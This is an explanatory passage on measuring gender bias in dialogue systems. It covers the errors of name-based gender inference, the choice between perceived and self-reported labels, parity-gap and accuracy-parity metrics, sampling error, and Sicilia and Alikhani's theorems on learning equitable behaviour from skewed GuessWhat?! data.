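Researchers seldom have photographs of users or contact-centre workers, so they often infer gender from first names. A name tool looks up how many men and women in its records have a particular name and returns the more common gender. The result is roughly what a stranger would guess from the name, and the tool works well when its records cover the population being studied.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several gender-classification tools on 300 authors cited in political science journals. Every tool matched a human coder on at least 97% of the authors whom both could classify. Two human coders working from public profiles also agreed with each other on 97.1% of genders. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.94.

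Results are much worse for some countries. *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* (2016) compared name tools with Face++, a service that judges gender from a photograph of a face:

| Country | People tested | Genderize (name) | Face++ (photograph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82 | 94% | 87% |
| United States | 419 | 83% | 91% |
| India | 29 | 78% | 83% |
| Brazil | 44 | 44% | 81% |
| China | 113 | 28% | 65% |
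| South Korea | 27 | 11% | 74% |

Several of these samples are tiny and the tools have changed since, but when *The Legibility Gap* (2026) queried Genderize again in 2024, the tool still recognised far fewer Eastern names than Western ones.

Chinese names are especially difficult in the Latin alphabet, where names with different characters can have the same spelling. Pipal and colleagues took 10,000 spellings from records of company shareholders and deliberately included many that men and women share. Even a tool that always chose the more common gender would be right about only 79.7% of the people with these names. They compared name tools with language models, which could answer "Unknown":

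| Tool | Names it labelled | Agreement with the more common gender, among those names |
|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% |
| "gender" package, based on US records | 3.8% | 56.5% |

The language models look more accurate partly because they labelled only the easier names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize labelled, each agreed with the more common gender 85.4% of the time. Gemini still agreed more often than Genderize on the names they both labelled, 87.7% against 80.9%. Haiku and Gemini are small models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but no model can recover a gender distinction that is lost in a name's spelling. A researcher who drops the unlabelled names also drops most people with ambiguous names, whom a dialogue system may treat differently.

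Tools that infer gender from names make most of their errors on women and non-binary people. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey by Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in which 19,924 scholars reported their own gender. The tools misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men, and even the best tool misclassified 43% of Chinese women. Every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents. Trans people may be classified correctly if they have changed their names, but a company's records may still contain their old names.

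The choice of tool can shift errors from one gender to the other. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) checked two methods on the same 2,351 researchers. The study's own method was wrong about 2.4% of the people it labelled as men and 4.2% of those it labelled as women. For an older method, the error rates were 1.8% and 12.3%.

### Writing style and voice

A transcript without names leaves only the way a person writes. For *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan and colleagues trained programs to recognise the gender of the person speaking, spoken to or spoken about. They needed labels for eight existing datasets and had to find them in very different ways:

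| Text | Whose gender | Where the label came from |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | Person spoken about | Counts of "he", "she" and "they" |
| Image Chat | Person spoken about | A program that captions pictures |
| Yelp reviews | Writer | Another classifier, when it was very confident |
| ConvAI2 and LIGHT conversations | Speaker and addressee | The character each worker was playing |
| Film subtitles | Speaker and addressee | Names and family words, with the next character to speak taken as the addressee |

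Few of these labels record the gender of the person who wrote the words. A young man may have written the lines of a character whose description begins "I am an old woman". The Image Chat labels depend on a captioning program, and such programs can misgender women far more often than men, as the previous section described. The label "neutral" covers both non-binary characters and things without a gender, such as a magic tree, so it cannot be used to measure how a corpus treats non-binary people. A fourth label, "unknown", covers texts that don't indicate gender, such as "Hello!"

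The resulting classifier was weak at identifying speakers' gender. Its accuracy, averaged over men and women, was 69.5% for Yelp reviewers, 58.7% for LIGHT speakers, 58.1% for film characters and 54.8% for ConvAI2 speakers, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even the Yelp figure only measures agreement with the earlier classifier that supplied the labels.

Dinan and colleagues also built a cleaner test by asking workers to rewrite lines so that most readers would guess the speaker's gender. A classifier trained only to identify the speaker's gender was right on 78% of these lines. But the workers often relied on stereotypes. One changed a chef into "a chef and nfl player" and was certain that readers would think of a man. A classifier that does well on this test may therefore have learned the stereotypes. Today's language models can pick up subtler cues, but a customer's two-line message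 about a late parcel may contain none.

Voice gives a listener more cues to gender, mainly pitch, resonance and intonation. A label based on voice still reflects how the speaker is perceived, and the pitch ranges of men and women overlap. Such labels are especially likely to be wrong for some trans people. Testosterone usually deepens a trans man's voice, but oestrogen does not raise a trans woman's, so a program that relies on pitch may label her as a man unless she has trained her voice. Non-binary people have no characteristic pitch that a program could use to recognise them.

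### Self-report

Of these methods, only asking people can establish their gender identity and reliably include non-binary and trans people. When Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky asked their annotators an optional question about gender, 97.9% answered it. But paid workers answering researchers are not typical customers, and people who expect to be treated badly may be the most likely to skip the question.

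Users can report their own gender, but the people they talk about usually can't, because they are absent from the conversation. Even a large study may also have too few non-binary people for a precise comparison. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, the 139 non-binary scholars were only 0.7% of respondents.

Small studies often merge gender groups. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight men, eight women and nine non-binary or transgender people about ChatGPT. They defined "women" as those whose gender matches the one they were assigned at birth, so trans women belong to the third group. Merging the groups gave the researchers enough people to discuss experiences that men and women had not reported, such as condescending answers. However, the combined results cannot show whether trans women's experiences resemble those of other women or those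 of non-binary people.

### Whether to use perceived or self-reported gender

Perceived gender suits tests for discrimination because a system can respond only to the information it receives. Suppose a booking system knows its users only by name and serves men better than women. A woman called Alex, whom the system treats as a man, gets the better service. If a study labels users by self-reported gender, her good result counts among the women's, and the study understates the system's bias. If it instead uses the gender people perceive from the name, her result counts among the men's, which matches how the system treated her.

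The argument for using annotators' perceptions of gender works only if the annotators have the same information as the system. Labels based on profile photographs would be unsuitable for a system that receives only names. In GuessWhat?!, the players and the program are given the same picture, which supports using the players' perceptions.

Misgendering is the strongest reason to prefer self-reported gender labels. If every annotator takes a trans woman for a man, a program that calls her "he" is scored as correct, even though the error could hurt her. Burns and colleagues accordingly say that their caption-based labels record outward appearance, not identity.

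Labels for perceived gender also tend to have only two values. Gaba and colleagues cite research by Scheuerman and colleagues showing that commercial face-analysis services performed worse for transgender people and could not classify anyone as non-binary. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), which describes the relabelling of people in a large photograph collection, acknowledges that perceived-gender labels let researchers check for unequal treatment but can also reinforce the idea that everyone is visibly a man or a woman.

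A study that collects both labels can test for unequal service and misgendering. It can also test whether people whose appearance or name does not match their gender identity fare worse than others.

Annotators can rarely be sure of a stranger's gender from a photograph. *REVISE* recommends giving annotators clearer instructions and removing gender labels where nobody could determine the gender. The pictures themselves should stay in the test, because a program is most likely to default to "he" when the evidence is unclear. Researchers could label these pictures "unclear" and check whether the program uses a neutral phrase.

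### Consent and the law

The people in COCO's photographs never agreed to have strangers label their gender, and most users do not know when a company infers theirs. In the European Union, gender linked to an identifiable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether the person stated it or a program inferred it. An organisation needs a legal basis to hold it and may collect only what its purpose requires. The regulation gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include health, sex life and sexual orientation but not gender. However, a record that someone is transgender may reveal information about their health.

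Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 bear on gender labels. In January, the court held that a French railway company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" did not need this information to sell a ticket. A booking service that wants gender data for a fairness test would need a separate justification for collecting it. In March, in a case about a Hungarian register, the court held that authorities must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity and may not demand proof of surgery.

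The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban does not cover inferring gender. An exception in the act lets developers use special-category data to find and correct bias, provided that other data would not be enough and that they delete the special-category data afterwards.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws differ. Oregon, Delaware and New Jersey treat a person's status as transgender or non-binary as sensitive data, and businesses covered by these laws need consent to process it. Adding "non-binary" to a form that offers only "man" and "woman" can trigger this requirement, so companies have a legal incentive to leave the option out.

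## The parity gap and the choice of what to score

Comparing a system's behaviour across genders involves scoring each dialogue and then comparing the average scores. Sicilia and Alikhani express this comparison as a condition called score parity:

E[s(D, 0) | A = 0] = E[s(D, 1) | A = 1]

D is a randomly chosen dialogue, and A is the protected attribute, which is 1 for the gender being studied and 0 otherwise. The scoring function s takes a dialogue and its value of A and returns a number from 0 to 1. E means the expected value, or long-run average, and the vertical line means "given that", so the right-hand side is the average score of dialogues with A = 1. Score parity holds when the two averages are equal.

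The parity gap measures how far a system is from this condition:

Δ = |E[s(D, 0) | A = 0] − E[s(D, 1) | A = 1]|

The outer bars remove the sign, so the gap lies between 0 and 1 and does not show which group scored higher. Researchers often multiply it by 100 and report it in points.

Each average covers only one group, so the gap does not depend on how common either group is. Suppose a system makes an error in 60% of dialogues about women and in 5% of other dialogues. If a tenth of the dialogues are about women, the overall error rate is 10.5%, and if half are, it is 32.5%. The gap is 55 points in both cases.

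The definition does not specify what to score, and this choice can completely change the result.

### Scoring tone

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a booking system is less courteous when a request is about a woman. A classifier rates the sentiment of each dialogue from 0 (hostile) to 1 (warm). If the average is 0.82 for dialogues about women and 0.85 for the others, the gap is 0.03. A toxicity classifier would work the same way.

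These ratings don't depend on A, so s(D, 0) = s(D, 1). Score parity then corresponds to demographic parity, which requires outputs to have the same distribution across groups. Demographic parity suits tone because a customer's mother and father deserve the same courtesy.

Score parity compares only averages, so it can miss differences in how scores are spread. If every dialogue about men scores 0.5, while half of those about women score 0.1 and half score 0.9, the gap is zero even though many of the dialogues about women are hostile.

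The classifier can also create a gap. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports how several automatic scorers rated a set of template sentences. Scores for regard, meaning how favourably a text portrays someone, differed by only about 0.02 between female and male sentences. A scorer that measures the gender associations of words showed noticeable differences. The survey advises researchers to correct such scorers before attributing unfairness to a model.

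Equal treatment is also the wrong aim for some content. An assistant that answers questions about the US military draft should give men and women different answers, because compulsory service applies only to men. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them rewarded treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 new questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between two groups. Their DiffAware score is the share of that half on which the model picks the right group, and random guessing would score one-third. A second score, CtxtAware, measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should.

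Wang and colleagues found that language models often failed to recognise relevant differences, and that existing methods for reducing bias could make this worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that models lack the ability, and proposes that models apply the easier rule of treating everyone alike instead of working out whether a difference matters. On either explanation, a small gap in the content of answers could mean that a system is ignoring a difference that matters to the user.

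### Scoring gendered words

Demographic parity does not suit pronouns, because they should differ between dialogues about women and dialogues about men. As in the consensus label, v(D) is 1 if a dialogue contains a listed word for women and 0 otherwise. If v(D) is the score, parity requires the same share p of dialogues in each group to contain a word such as "she". The system then omits female words in a share 1 − p of the dialogues about women and wrongly uses them in a share p of the dialogues about men. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more.

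*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives a general version of this result for classifiers that satisfy demographic parity. At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for which the correct answer is "yes". Here the base rate is 1 for dialogues about women and 0 for the others, so at least one group again has an error rate of at least 50%.

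Accuracy parity avoids this problem by requiring equal error rates instead of equal outputs. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect classifier can satisfy accuracy parity even when the thing it predicts is the protected attribute itself. Sicilia and Alikhani apply the idea to dialogue with the scoring function

s(D, A) = |A − v(D)|

The score is 0 when the system uses a female word in a dialogue about a woman or uses none in any other dialogue, and 1 otherwise. Each group's average score is therefore its error rate.

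Suppose a system holds 100 dialogues about women and omits a female word in 60 of them. In 100 other dialogues, it wrongly uses a female word in five. The average scores are 0.60 and 0.05, so the parity gap is 0.55. If v(D) were the score, the averages would be 0.40 and 0.05, and the gap would be 0.35. That gap has no clear meaning as a measure of bias, because a perfect system would have a gap of 1.

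The function v only checks whether a listed word appears somewhere in the dialogue. A program could ask "Is it the woman?" and then "Is he on the left?" about the same person, and the dialogue would count as correct for female gender. A dialogue with ten gender mistakes also scores no worse than a dialogue with one.

### What belongs in the comparison group

The comparison group for female gender includes pictures without people, such as the earlier bowl of fruit. A system will rarely write "she" about fruit, so adding these pictures lowers the comparison group's error rate without changing how the system refers to people. In the worked example, suppose that only 25 of the 100 other dialogues involve people and that all five errors occur in those 25. Their error rate is 20%, and using only them as the comparison group reduces the gap from 0.55 to 0.40.

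Both figures are correct, but they measure different comparisons. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) lists several possible comparisons, including one group against another, each group against the best-performing group, and each group against everyone else. Sicilia and Alikhani use the last. A researcher who wants to know whether a system treats women worse than men should compare those two groups directly.

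To study several genders, Sicilia and Alikhani calculate a separate gap for each, and they count a system as equitable only if every gap is zero. The same procedure could cover non-binary people, but references to them would be hard to identify with a word list because "they" can refer to one non-binary person, to someone of unknown gender or to a group.

Accuracy parity also relies on the context to determine which words are correct. If a system mentions a female scientist in a general conversation about science, where A = 0, the formula counts the mention as an error, although many teachers would welcome it.

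Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, examine this problem in text where the model invents a person. They asked each of six language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States, and women made up between 77% and 100% of the characters, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population, so the gap is larger when the comparison is with chief executives. No single character's gender is a mistake, because an invented person has no true gender. Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers have to justify a target distribution before they can call the output unfair. The same applies when a dialogue system invents a customer or a doctor as an example, but not when a user asks for a film for "my mom", because the user has already supplied the gender.

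### Why a zero gap can be misleading

A parity gap of zero only shows that the two averages are equal. The table compares the gaps of six systems for female gender:

| System | Omits a female word for women | Wrongly uses one for others | Gap, scoring errors | Gap, scoring presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Worked example | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Wrong half the time for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
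| Never uses a female word | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Always uses a female word | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The system that is always right and the one that is always wrong have the same gap under both scores, so calculating both gaps would not distinguish them. The system that is wrong half the time has no gap under either score, but it is too unreliable to be useful.

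A developer can therefore close a gap by making the system worse. If the system in the worked example wrongly used "she" in 60% of the other dialogues, its gap would fall from 0.55 to zero, but no woman would receive better service. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and argues that it makes sense only under a strict egalitarianism that values equality for its own sake and ignores welfare. Most people who object to a system misgendering women would not be satisfied if it misgendered men more often.

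Recent research on generated text addresses this problem by considering quality as well as the gap. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, studied models that write reports on chest X-rays. They define the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group averages, and warn that uniformly poor performance can make it misleadingly small. They therefore combine the two in an equity-scaled score:

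equity-scaled score = average quality / (1 + gap)

A larger gap lowers the score, and so does poor quality. This is an improvement on the gap alone, but a weak model can still outscore a stronger one. In one comparison across age groups, Bhosale and colleagues' own model had an overall quality of 40.03 out of 100 and an equity-scaled score of 1.27. DeepSeek-VL2 had an overall quality of only 10.44 but an equity-scaled score of 2.02. The formula implies a gap of about 31 points for Bhosale and colleagues' model and about 4 for DeepSeek-VL2.

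The result also depends on the units. If quality and gaps are fractions instead of points, the same figures give about 0.31 for Bhosale and colleagues' model and 0.10 for DeepSeek-VL2. The ranking reverses because the 1 in the formula is negligible beside a gap of 31 points but large beside a gap of 0.31.

Setting a minimum quality standard avoids this trade-off. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (2026) calculates separate gaps for several properties of persuasive messages, including formality, emotion and word choice, and aims to reduce them all while keeping average personalisation quality above a fixed level. The operator of a booking system could similarly reduce gaps in tone and pronoun errors while requiring a minimum rate of successful bookings. The operator would need to apply that minimum to each gender separately, because an average can hide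 a decline for one group.

### Gender-neutral language

A system that always writes "the person" never misgenders anyone, but it has the largest possible gap under accuracy parity. Its average score is 1 on dialogues about women, because it always omits a female word, and 0 on other dialogues, because it never wrongly uses one. If the score is instead v(D), which records only whether a female word is present, the system's gap is 0.

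The accuracy-parity result looks perverse to people who favour gender-neutral language. "The person" is accurate for everyone, including people whose appearance does not match their gender identity. But when the person is a woman, the formula treats this phrase and a wrong "he" as the same mistake, because neither contains a female word.

Calculating a second gap for male gender does not separate these two mistakes. Suppose every dialogue concerns one person, who is either a man or a woman:

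| Wording for everyone | Female word omitted for women | Male word used for women | Male word omitted for men | Gap for female gender | Gap for male gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The person" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| "He" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Neither system ever uses a female word for a man. One misgenders nobody and the other misgenders every woman, but their gaps are identical, so the difference is visible only in the error rates behind the gaps.

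The argument for counting omissions as errors is that gendered words can help with the task. If a photograph shows a man and a woman each holding an umbrella, "Is the woman holding it?" identifies the right umbrella, while "Is the person holding it?" does not. A consensus label of 1 shows that every player used a gendered word, but not that they needed one, because "the person on the left" might have worked just as well.

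Descriptions of photographs for blind people raise the same conflict. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) found that Facebook's policy was to leave gender out of its automatic descriptions. In 2020, Google also replaced "man" and "woman" with labels such as "person" in its image-recognition service, on the grounds that appearance does not establish gender. Yet research cited in the paper found that blind users of social networks wanted to know the gender of people in photographs. In another study, blind users usually preferred concrete visual details to identity categories. Unlike a sighted player of GuessWhat?!, who can check the picture, a blind user may have no other way to learn what the description leaves out.

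Other researchers avoid counting neutral wording as an error. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) assigns a gender to generated biographies by counting pronouns and leaves ambiguous biographies unassigned. This is reasonable for comparing the quality of texts about men and women, but it would not show whether a system used neutral language mostly for women.

In their caption study, Burns and colleagues keep neutral words as a separate outcome. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the shares of right, wrong and neutral words for women with those for men. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical, and it fell from 0.121 with standard training to 0.018 with their Equalizer method. Like the parity gap, it would be 0 for a system that was equally bad for everyone.

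Burns and colleagues also warn that a model with no gendered words in its vocabulary would score well if neutral words never counted as errors. To measure when people find gender worth mentioning, they labelled a photograph "man" or "woman" only if enough of its five caption writers had mentioned that gender, and "neutral" otherwise. A neutral word counted as correct only for a neutral photograph. Equalizer did worse than the other models when a single mention was enough for a gendered label, because it often chose neutral words, but it did better when the label required at least three mentions.

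A fair score for task-oriented dialogue would distinguish three failures: using the wrong gender, using a neutral phrase that leaves the other party unsure who is meant, and using a gendered word when the evidence is unclear. It would count a neutral phrase as correct when the phrase is enough for the task. Sicilia and Alikhani's human check came closer to this than their automatic score because the annotators considered whether an omission mattered.

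### Sampling error

Researchers calculate a gap from a limited number of dialogues, so chance affects it. For two separate groups with error rates p₁ and p₀ and n₁ and n₀ dialogues, the standard error of the difference is approximately

σ = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

The 95% margin is about 1.96 times this figure. In the worked example, σ is 0.054 and the margin is about 0.11, so the gap of 0.55 is far too large to be chance.

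Smaller gaps are harder to establish. Suppose both groups have an error rate near 30% and the researcher has 50 dialogues from each. The standard error is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/50), or 0.092, which gives a margin of about 18 points. A measured difference of 15 points would be consistent with no real difference. Samples of this size are common when people judge the dialogues, as they did in the GuessWhat?! study.

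Taking the absolute value also inflates the average measured gap. If two groups have the same true error rate, chance will sometimes favour one and sometimes the other. Over many repetitions, the signed differences average to zero, but the absolute differences cannot cancel because none of them is negative. Their average is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, which is about 7 points for 50 dialogues per group.

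The table shows how both figures shrink as the groups get larger, for error rates of 30%:

| Dialogues per group | 95% margin | Average measured gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 points | 7.3 points |
| 200 | 9 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,600 | 3 points | 1.3 points |

Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 650 dialogues per group. The upward bias matters less when the true gap is large. With 50 dialogues per group, the measured gap would average about 11 points if the true gap were 10, and almost exactly 20 if the true gap were 20.

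Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, give the general formula for this average. They asked language models to write bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises about people in 40 occupations, and took the absolute difference between the shares of male and female texts for each occupation. They generated 30 texts per task and occupation with one family of models and 64 with another. By chance alone, a balanced model would score about 0.15 with 30 texts and 0.10 with 64. Averaging over the 40 occupations does not remove this excess, because chance pushes every occupation's difference upward. A model can therefore look more biased than another because the researchers generated fewer texts with it.

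Comparing more groups makes the problem worse. If three gender groups each have a true error rate of 30% and 50 dialogues, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates averages about 11 percentage points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) demonstrated the effect in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* with 100 simulated groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%. They measured how much accuracy varied between groups and calculated 95% intervals for that variation by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data). In 1,000 simulations, the ordinary intervals never included the true variation, which was zero, because resampling added more random variation to estimates that were already too high. After they corrected for both sources of error, the intervals included the true value 99.7% of the time.

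*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that ignoring this uncertainty leads to both false alarms and missed harms. It also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small groups, a particular concern for non-binary people. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) offers another way to calculate an interval from a small sample of labelled data. No method can make up for having few dialogues, though, so a wide interval is the correct result for a study with only ten dialogues about non-binary people.

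The automatic GuessWhat?! test is much larger, with about 1,600 cases on each side of the comparison for female gender, so its sampling margin is only a few points. But that margin does not cover variation between training runs. Sicilia and Alikhani measured the gap for a single run of each program, and another run could produce a program that uses gendered words differently. The margin also assumes that the cases are independent, but several dialogues about the same photograph add less information than the same number about different photographs.

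### Reporting both error rates

Reporting the error rates of both groups resolves most of these ambiguities. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* recommends reporting each group's result with its own confidence interval instead of only a difference or ratio. In the worked example, the error rate is 60% for women (interval about 50% to 69%) and 5% for the others (interval about 2% to 11%). These rates show that the system mostly fails by omitting female words, and readers can calculate the gap from them.

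Group averages can also show how a gap arose. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) measured how often essays written by a language model portrayed men and women as active and capable, using 400 essays for each gender and type of prompt:

| Prompt | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |

Almost all of the change in the gap came from the women's average score, which fell by half. A developer who saw only the gap could not tell whether the biased prompt had improved the portrayal of men or worsened that of women, and might try to tone down the essays about men, which had barely changed.

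## Whether a system can learn equal treatment from unbalanced dialogues

Sicilia and Alikhani argue that a corpus containing many more men than women may not need to be rebalanced before training. People who can see whom they are talking about usually choose the right words, so a system that learned to talk as people do in each situation would choose them too, even if few of its training dialogues involved women. They develop this idea into two theorems and test it on GuessWhat?!.

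### Test divergence

The argument needs a measure of how closely a system imitates people, and task success is a poor guide. Sicilia and Alikhani (2022), in *LEATHER*, cite a GuessWhat?! program that found the hidden object in 56.3% of games but repeated a question word for word in 96.5% of them. They propose a measure called test divergence. It compares a human dialogue with the system's dialogue in the same context, such as the same photograph and hidden object. A test h gives each dialogue a score from 0 to 1, and the test divergence is the average absolute difference between the two scores:

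TD = E[|h(D, A) − h(D̂, A)|]

D is the human dialogue, D̂ is the system's dialogue, and A is the protected attribute. The full definition also allows for chance, such as which rater reads the dialogue.

The test can measure almost any property of a dialogue. For example, h could be the share of questions about colour. If that share is one in five for a person and three in five for the program, the difference for that picture is 0.4. To study gender, Sicilia and Alikhani use the accuracy-parity score from the previous section, which is 0 when a dialogue uses gendered words correctly and 1 when it does not.

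Test divergence can reveal failures that the parity gap does not. For example, the earlier system that was wrong half the time for everyone has a parity gap of zero, but its test divergence is 0.5 if people make no errors.

A perfectly human-like system would not have the lowest test divergence, however, because people differ from one another. Suppose 70% of players use a word for a woman when they discuss a particular picture. Two players chosen at random then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but a program that always uses such a word differs from a random player only 30% of the time. Minimising test divergence therefore rewards always making the majority choice, as with the earlier program that called every silhouette "he".

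### A small divergence limits the gap

Theorem 3.1 concerns a system that imitates an "equitable goal", meaning a set of contexts and human dialogues in which A = 1 and A = 0 are equally common (balance) and the human dialogues have the same average score in both groups (score parity). If the system's test divergence from this goal is at most ε/2, its parity gap is at most ε.

The proof is short. Let x be the average human score, which is the same for both groups, and let e₁ and e₀ be the system's averages for A = 1 and A = 0. Each group supplies half of the dialogues, and an average of absolute differences is never smaller than the difference between the averages. Therefore

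TD ≥ ½|e₁ − x| + ½|e₀ − x|

The distance between e₁ and e₀ cannot be greater than the distance from e₁ to x plus the distance from x to e₀, so

Δ = |e₁ − e₀| ≤ |e₁ − x| + |e₀ − x| ≤ 2 × TD

For example, people might make errors in 5% of dialogues in both groups, while a system makes errors in 15% of dialogues about women and 5% of the others. The gap is then 0.10, and the test divergence must be at least 0.05.

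The result assumes that the human dialogues are fair. If they have a parity gap g, the same steps give the weaker bound Δ ≤ 2 × TD + g, because a system that imitates the dialogues perfectly also reproduces their gap.

Under Theorem 3.1, any training method that makes a system more human-like can also make it fairer if developers give it equitable dialogues to imitate. They could create such dialogues by editing or discarding data until the groups are balanced. Theorem 3.2 covers training on the skewed corpus as it is.

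### Learning from a skewed corpus

Theorem 3.2 relies on two premises about how the corpus differs from the equitable goal:

- **Context-awareness:** in any given context, people in the corpus speak as people in the goal do. In symbols, Pr(D | C) is the same in both, where C is the context. If the topic is a female scientist, for example, writers call her "she" even if the corpus has few female scientists.
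- **Context-preservation:** each group appears in the same kinds of context in both, so Pr(C | A) is the same. If a tenth of the women in the corpus are on snowboards, so are a tenth of the women in the goal.

If both premises hold, the corpus and the goal differ only in how common each group is, and reweighting the dialogues turns one into the other. Let β be the rarer group's share of the corpus. In the goal that share is one half, so each of the group's dialogues counts 1/(2β) times as much as before, while dialogues from the other group count less. No dialogue gains more weight than this, so

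TD on the goal ≤ TD on the corpus / (2β)

Since the gap is at most twice the test divergence on the goal, it is at most the test divergence on the corpus divided by β. The guarantee weakens as the group gets rarer. These are the limits for a system with a test divergence of 0.03 on the human corpus, ignoring sampling error:

| Rarer group's share (β) | Largest possible divergence on the goal | Largest possible parity gap |
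|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 33% | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the last row guarantees nothing. The other limits can be reached. For example, if women appear in a tenth of the dialogues, a system that makes errors in 30% of those and nowhere else has a divergence of exactly 0.03 and a gap of 0.30.

In GuessWhat?!, β is much smaller than the two-to-one ratio of men to women might suggest, because the comparison group for women also includes pictures without people. Sicilia and Alikhani estimate that keeping equal numbers of pictures labelled for men and women left less than a sixth of the training data. Pictures labelled for women therefore make up at most about a twelfth of the full data, or somewhat more if many pictures have both labels. At one-twelfth, the largest possible gap is 12 times the test divergence, and the theorem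 gives no guarantee unless that divergence is below 0.083.

### Whether the premises hold

Context-awareness is the most important premise and the easiest to doubt. If the people writing a corpus used the wrong gender for 20% of women and 2% of everyone else, a system that copied them exactly would have a test divergence of zero and a parity gap of 18 points. Sicilia and Alikhani consider the premise reasonable when people have enough background to infer someone's gender. But people also guess without that background, as annotators of COCO photographs did with people too small to identify. The premise is safer when a photograph is clear or an agent can see a customer's stated title than when a figure is distant or a stranger is known only by a username.

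Context-preservation can fail even if every writer chooses the right word. Theorem 3.2 protects women only on average, as the corpus portrays them, so it offers little protection in the rare cases that models learn least well. If 2% of the women in a corpus are on snowboards and a system gets all of them wrong, the overall error rate for women rises by only two points. A ski-hire company that used the system would see many more of these errors.

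The proof also assumes that the human dialogue, the system's dialogue and the gender label are independent of one another once the context is known. This is plausible when the label comes from someone who has seen only the picture, but less so for the consensus label, which researchers calculate from the dialogues.

### How many dialogues the guarantee needs

Developers train on a limited sample, and a system may fit that sample better than it fits new conversations. The full version of Theorem 3.2 allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

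2β × TD on the goal ≤ average difference on the m training dialogues + √[(ln|Θ| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

Θ is the set of parameter settings that training could produce, which the theorem assumes to be finite, and |Θ| is the number of settings in it. One layer of the GuessWhat?! program has 512 × 3,072 weights, or about 1.6 million. At 32 bits per weight, that layer alone has about 2 to the power of 50 million possible settings. With roughly 109,000 training dialogues, the square-root term is then about 13. Test divergence cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take over 170 billion independent dialogues.

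Sicilia and Alikhani note that other proof techniques may remove the assumption of a finite set. Developers can also avoid most of the problem by measuring test divergence on dialogues the system has not trained on. Only the finished system's settings then matter, and with 3,200 test dialogues and δ = 0.05 the term is about 0.024. But a developer who has labelled test dialogues can measure the parity gap directly, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to expect human-like training to help than as a way to certify a particular system.

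### Three ways to train the GuessWhat?! program

The experiment starts from the self-play program described earlier, which Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues introduced in *Beyond task success* (2018). The program makes 100 passes through the human games, then 100 more passes, mainly of self-play. In four out of five of these later passes, it plays new games, and the guesser learns from them to pick the right object. In the fifth, the question generator trains again on the human games to predict the players' questions.

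The guesser and the question generator share an encoder that summarises the picture and the conversation, so every change to it that helps the guesser also changes the information the question generator receives. Sicilia and Alikhani suspected that this was making the questions less human-like. In their mixed version, the guesser also has to find the object from human games during the self-play passes. This keeps the encoder closer to the one the question generator learned to use, though it gives the generator no extra practice with human wording.

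To check this explanation in their 2022 study, Sicilia and Alikhani grouped similar dialogues into clusters and compared the clusters that the program produced before and after it switched between the two kinds of training. Their statistic, the discrete energy distance, is

2 Pr(X ≠ Y) − Pr(X ≠ X′) − Pr(Y ≠ Y′)

X and Y are the clusters of dialogues drawn at random from before and after the switch, and X′ and Y′ are further draws from the same two sets. The distance is zero when the switch leaves the mix of clusters unchanged. Mixing in human games reduced the distance from 0.143 to 0.123. Two raters also judged how many questions were irrelevant, and the average difference from the human dialogues fell from 30.5 to 26.2 percentage points.

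The third version adds downsampling, which discards data until the groups are balanced. It mixes in human games only for pictures with a consensus label for men or women, in equal numbers. The initial training on human games still uses the full corpus.

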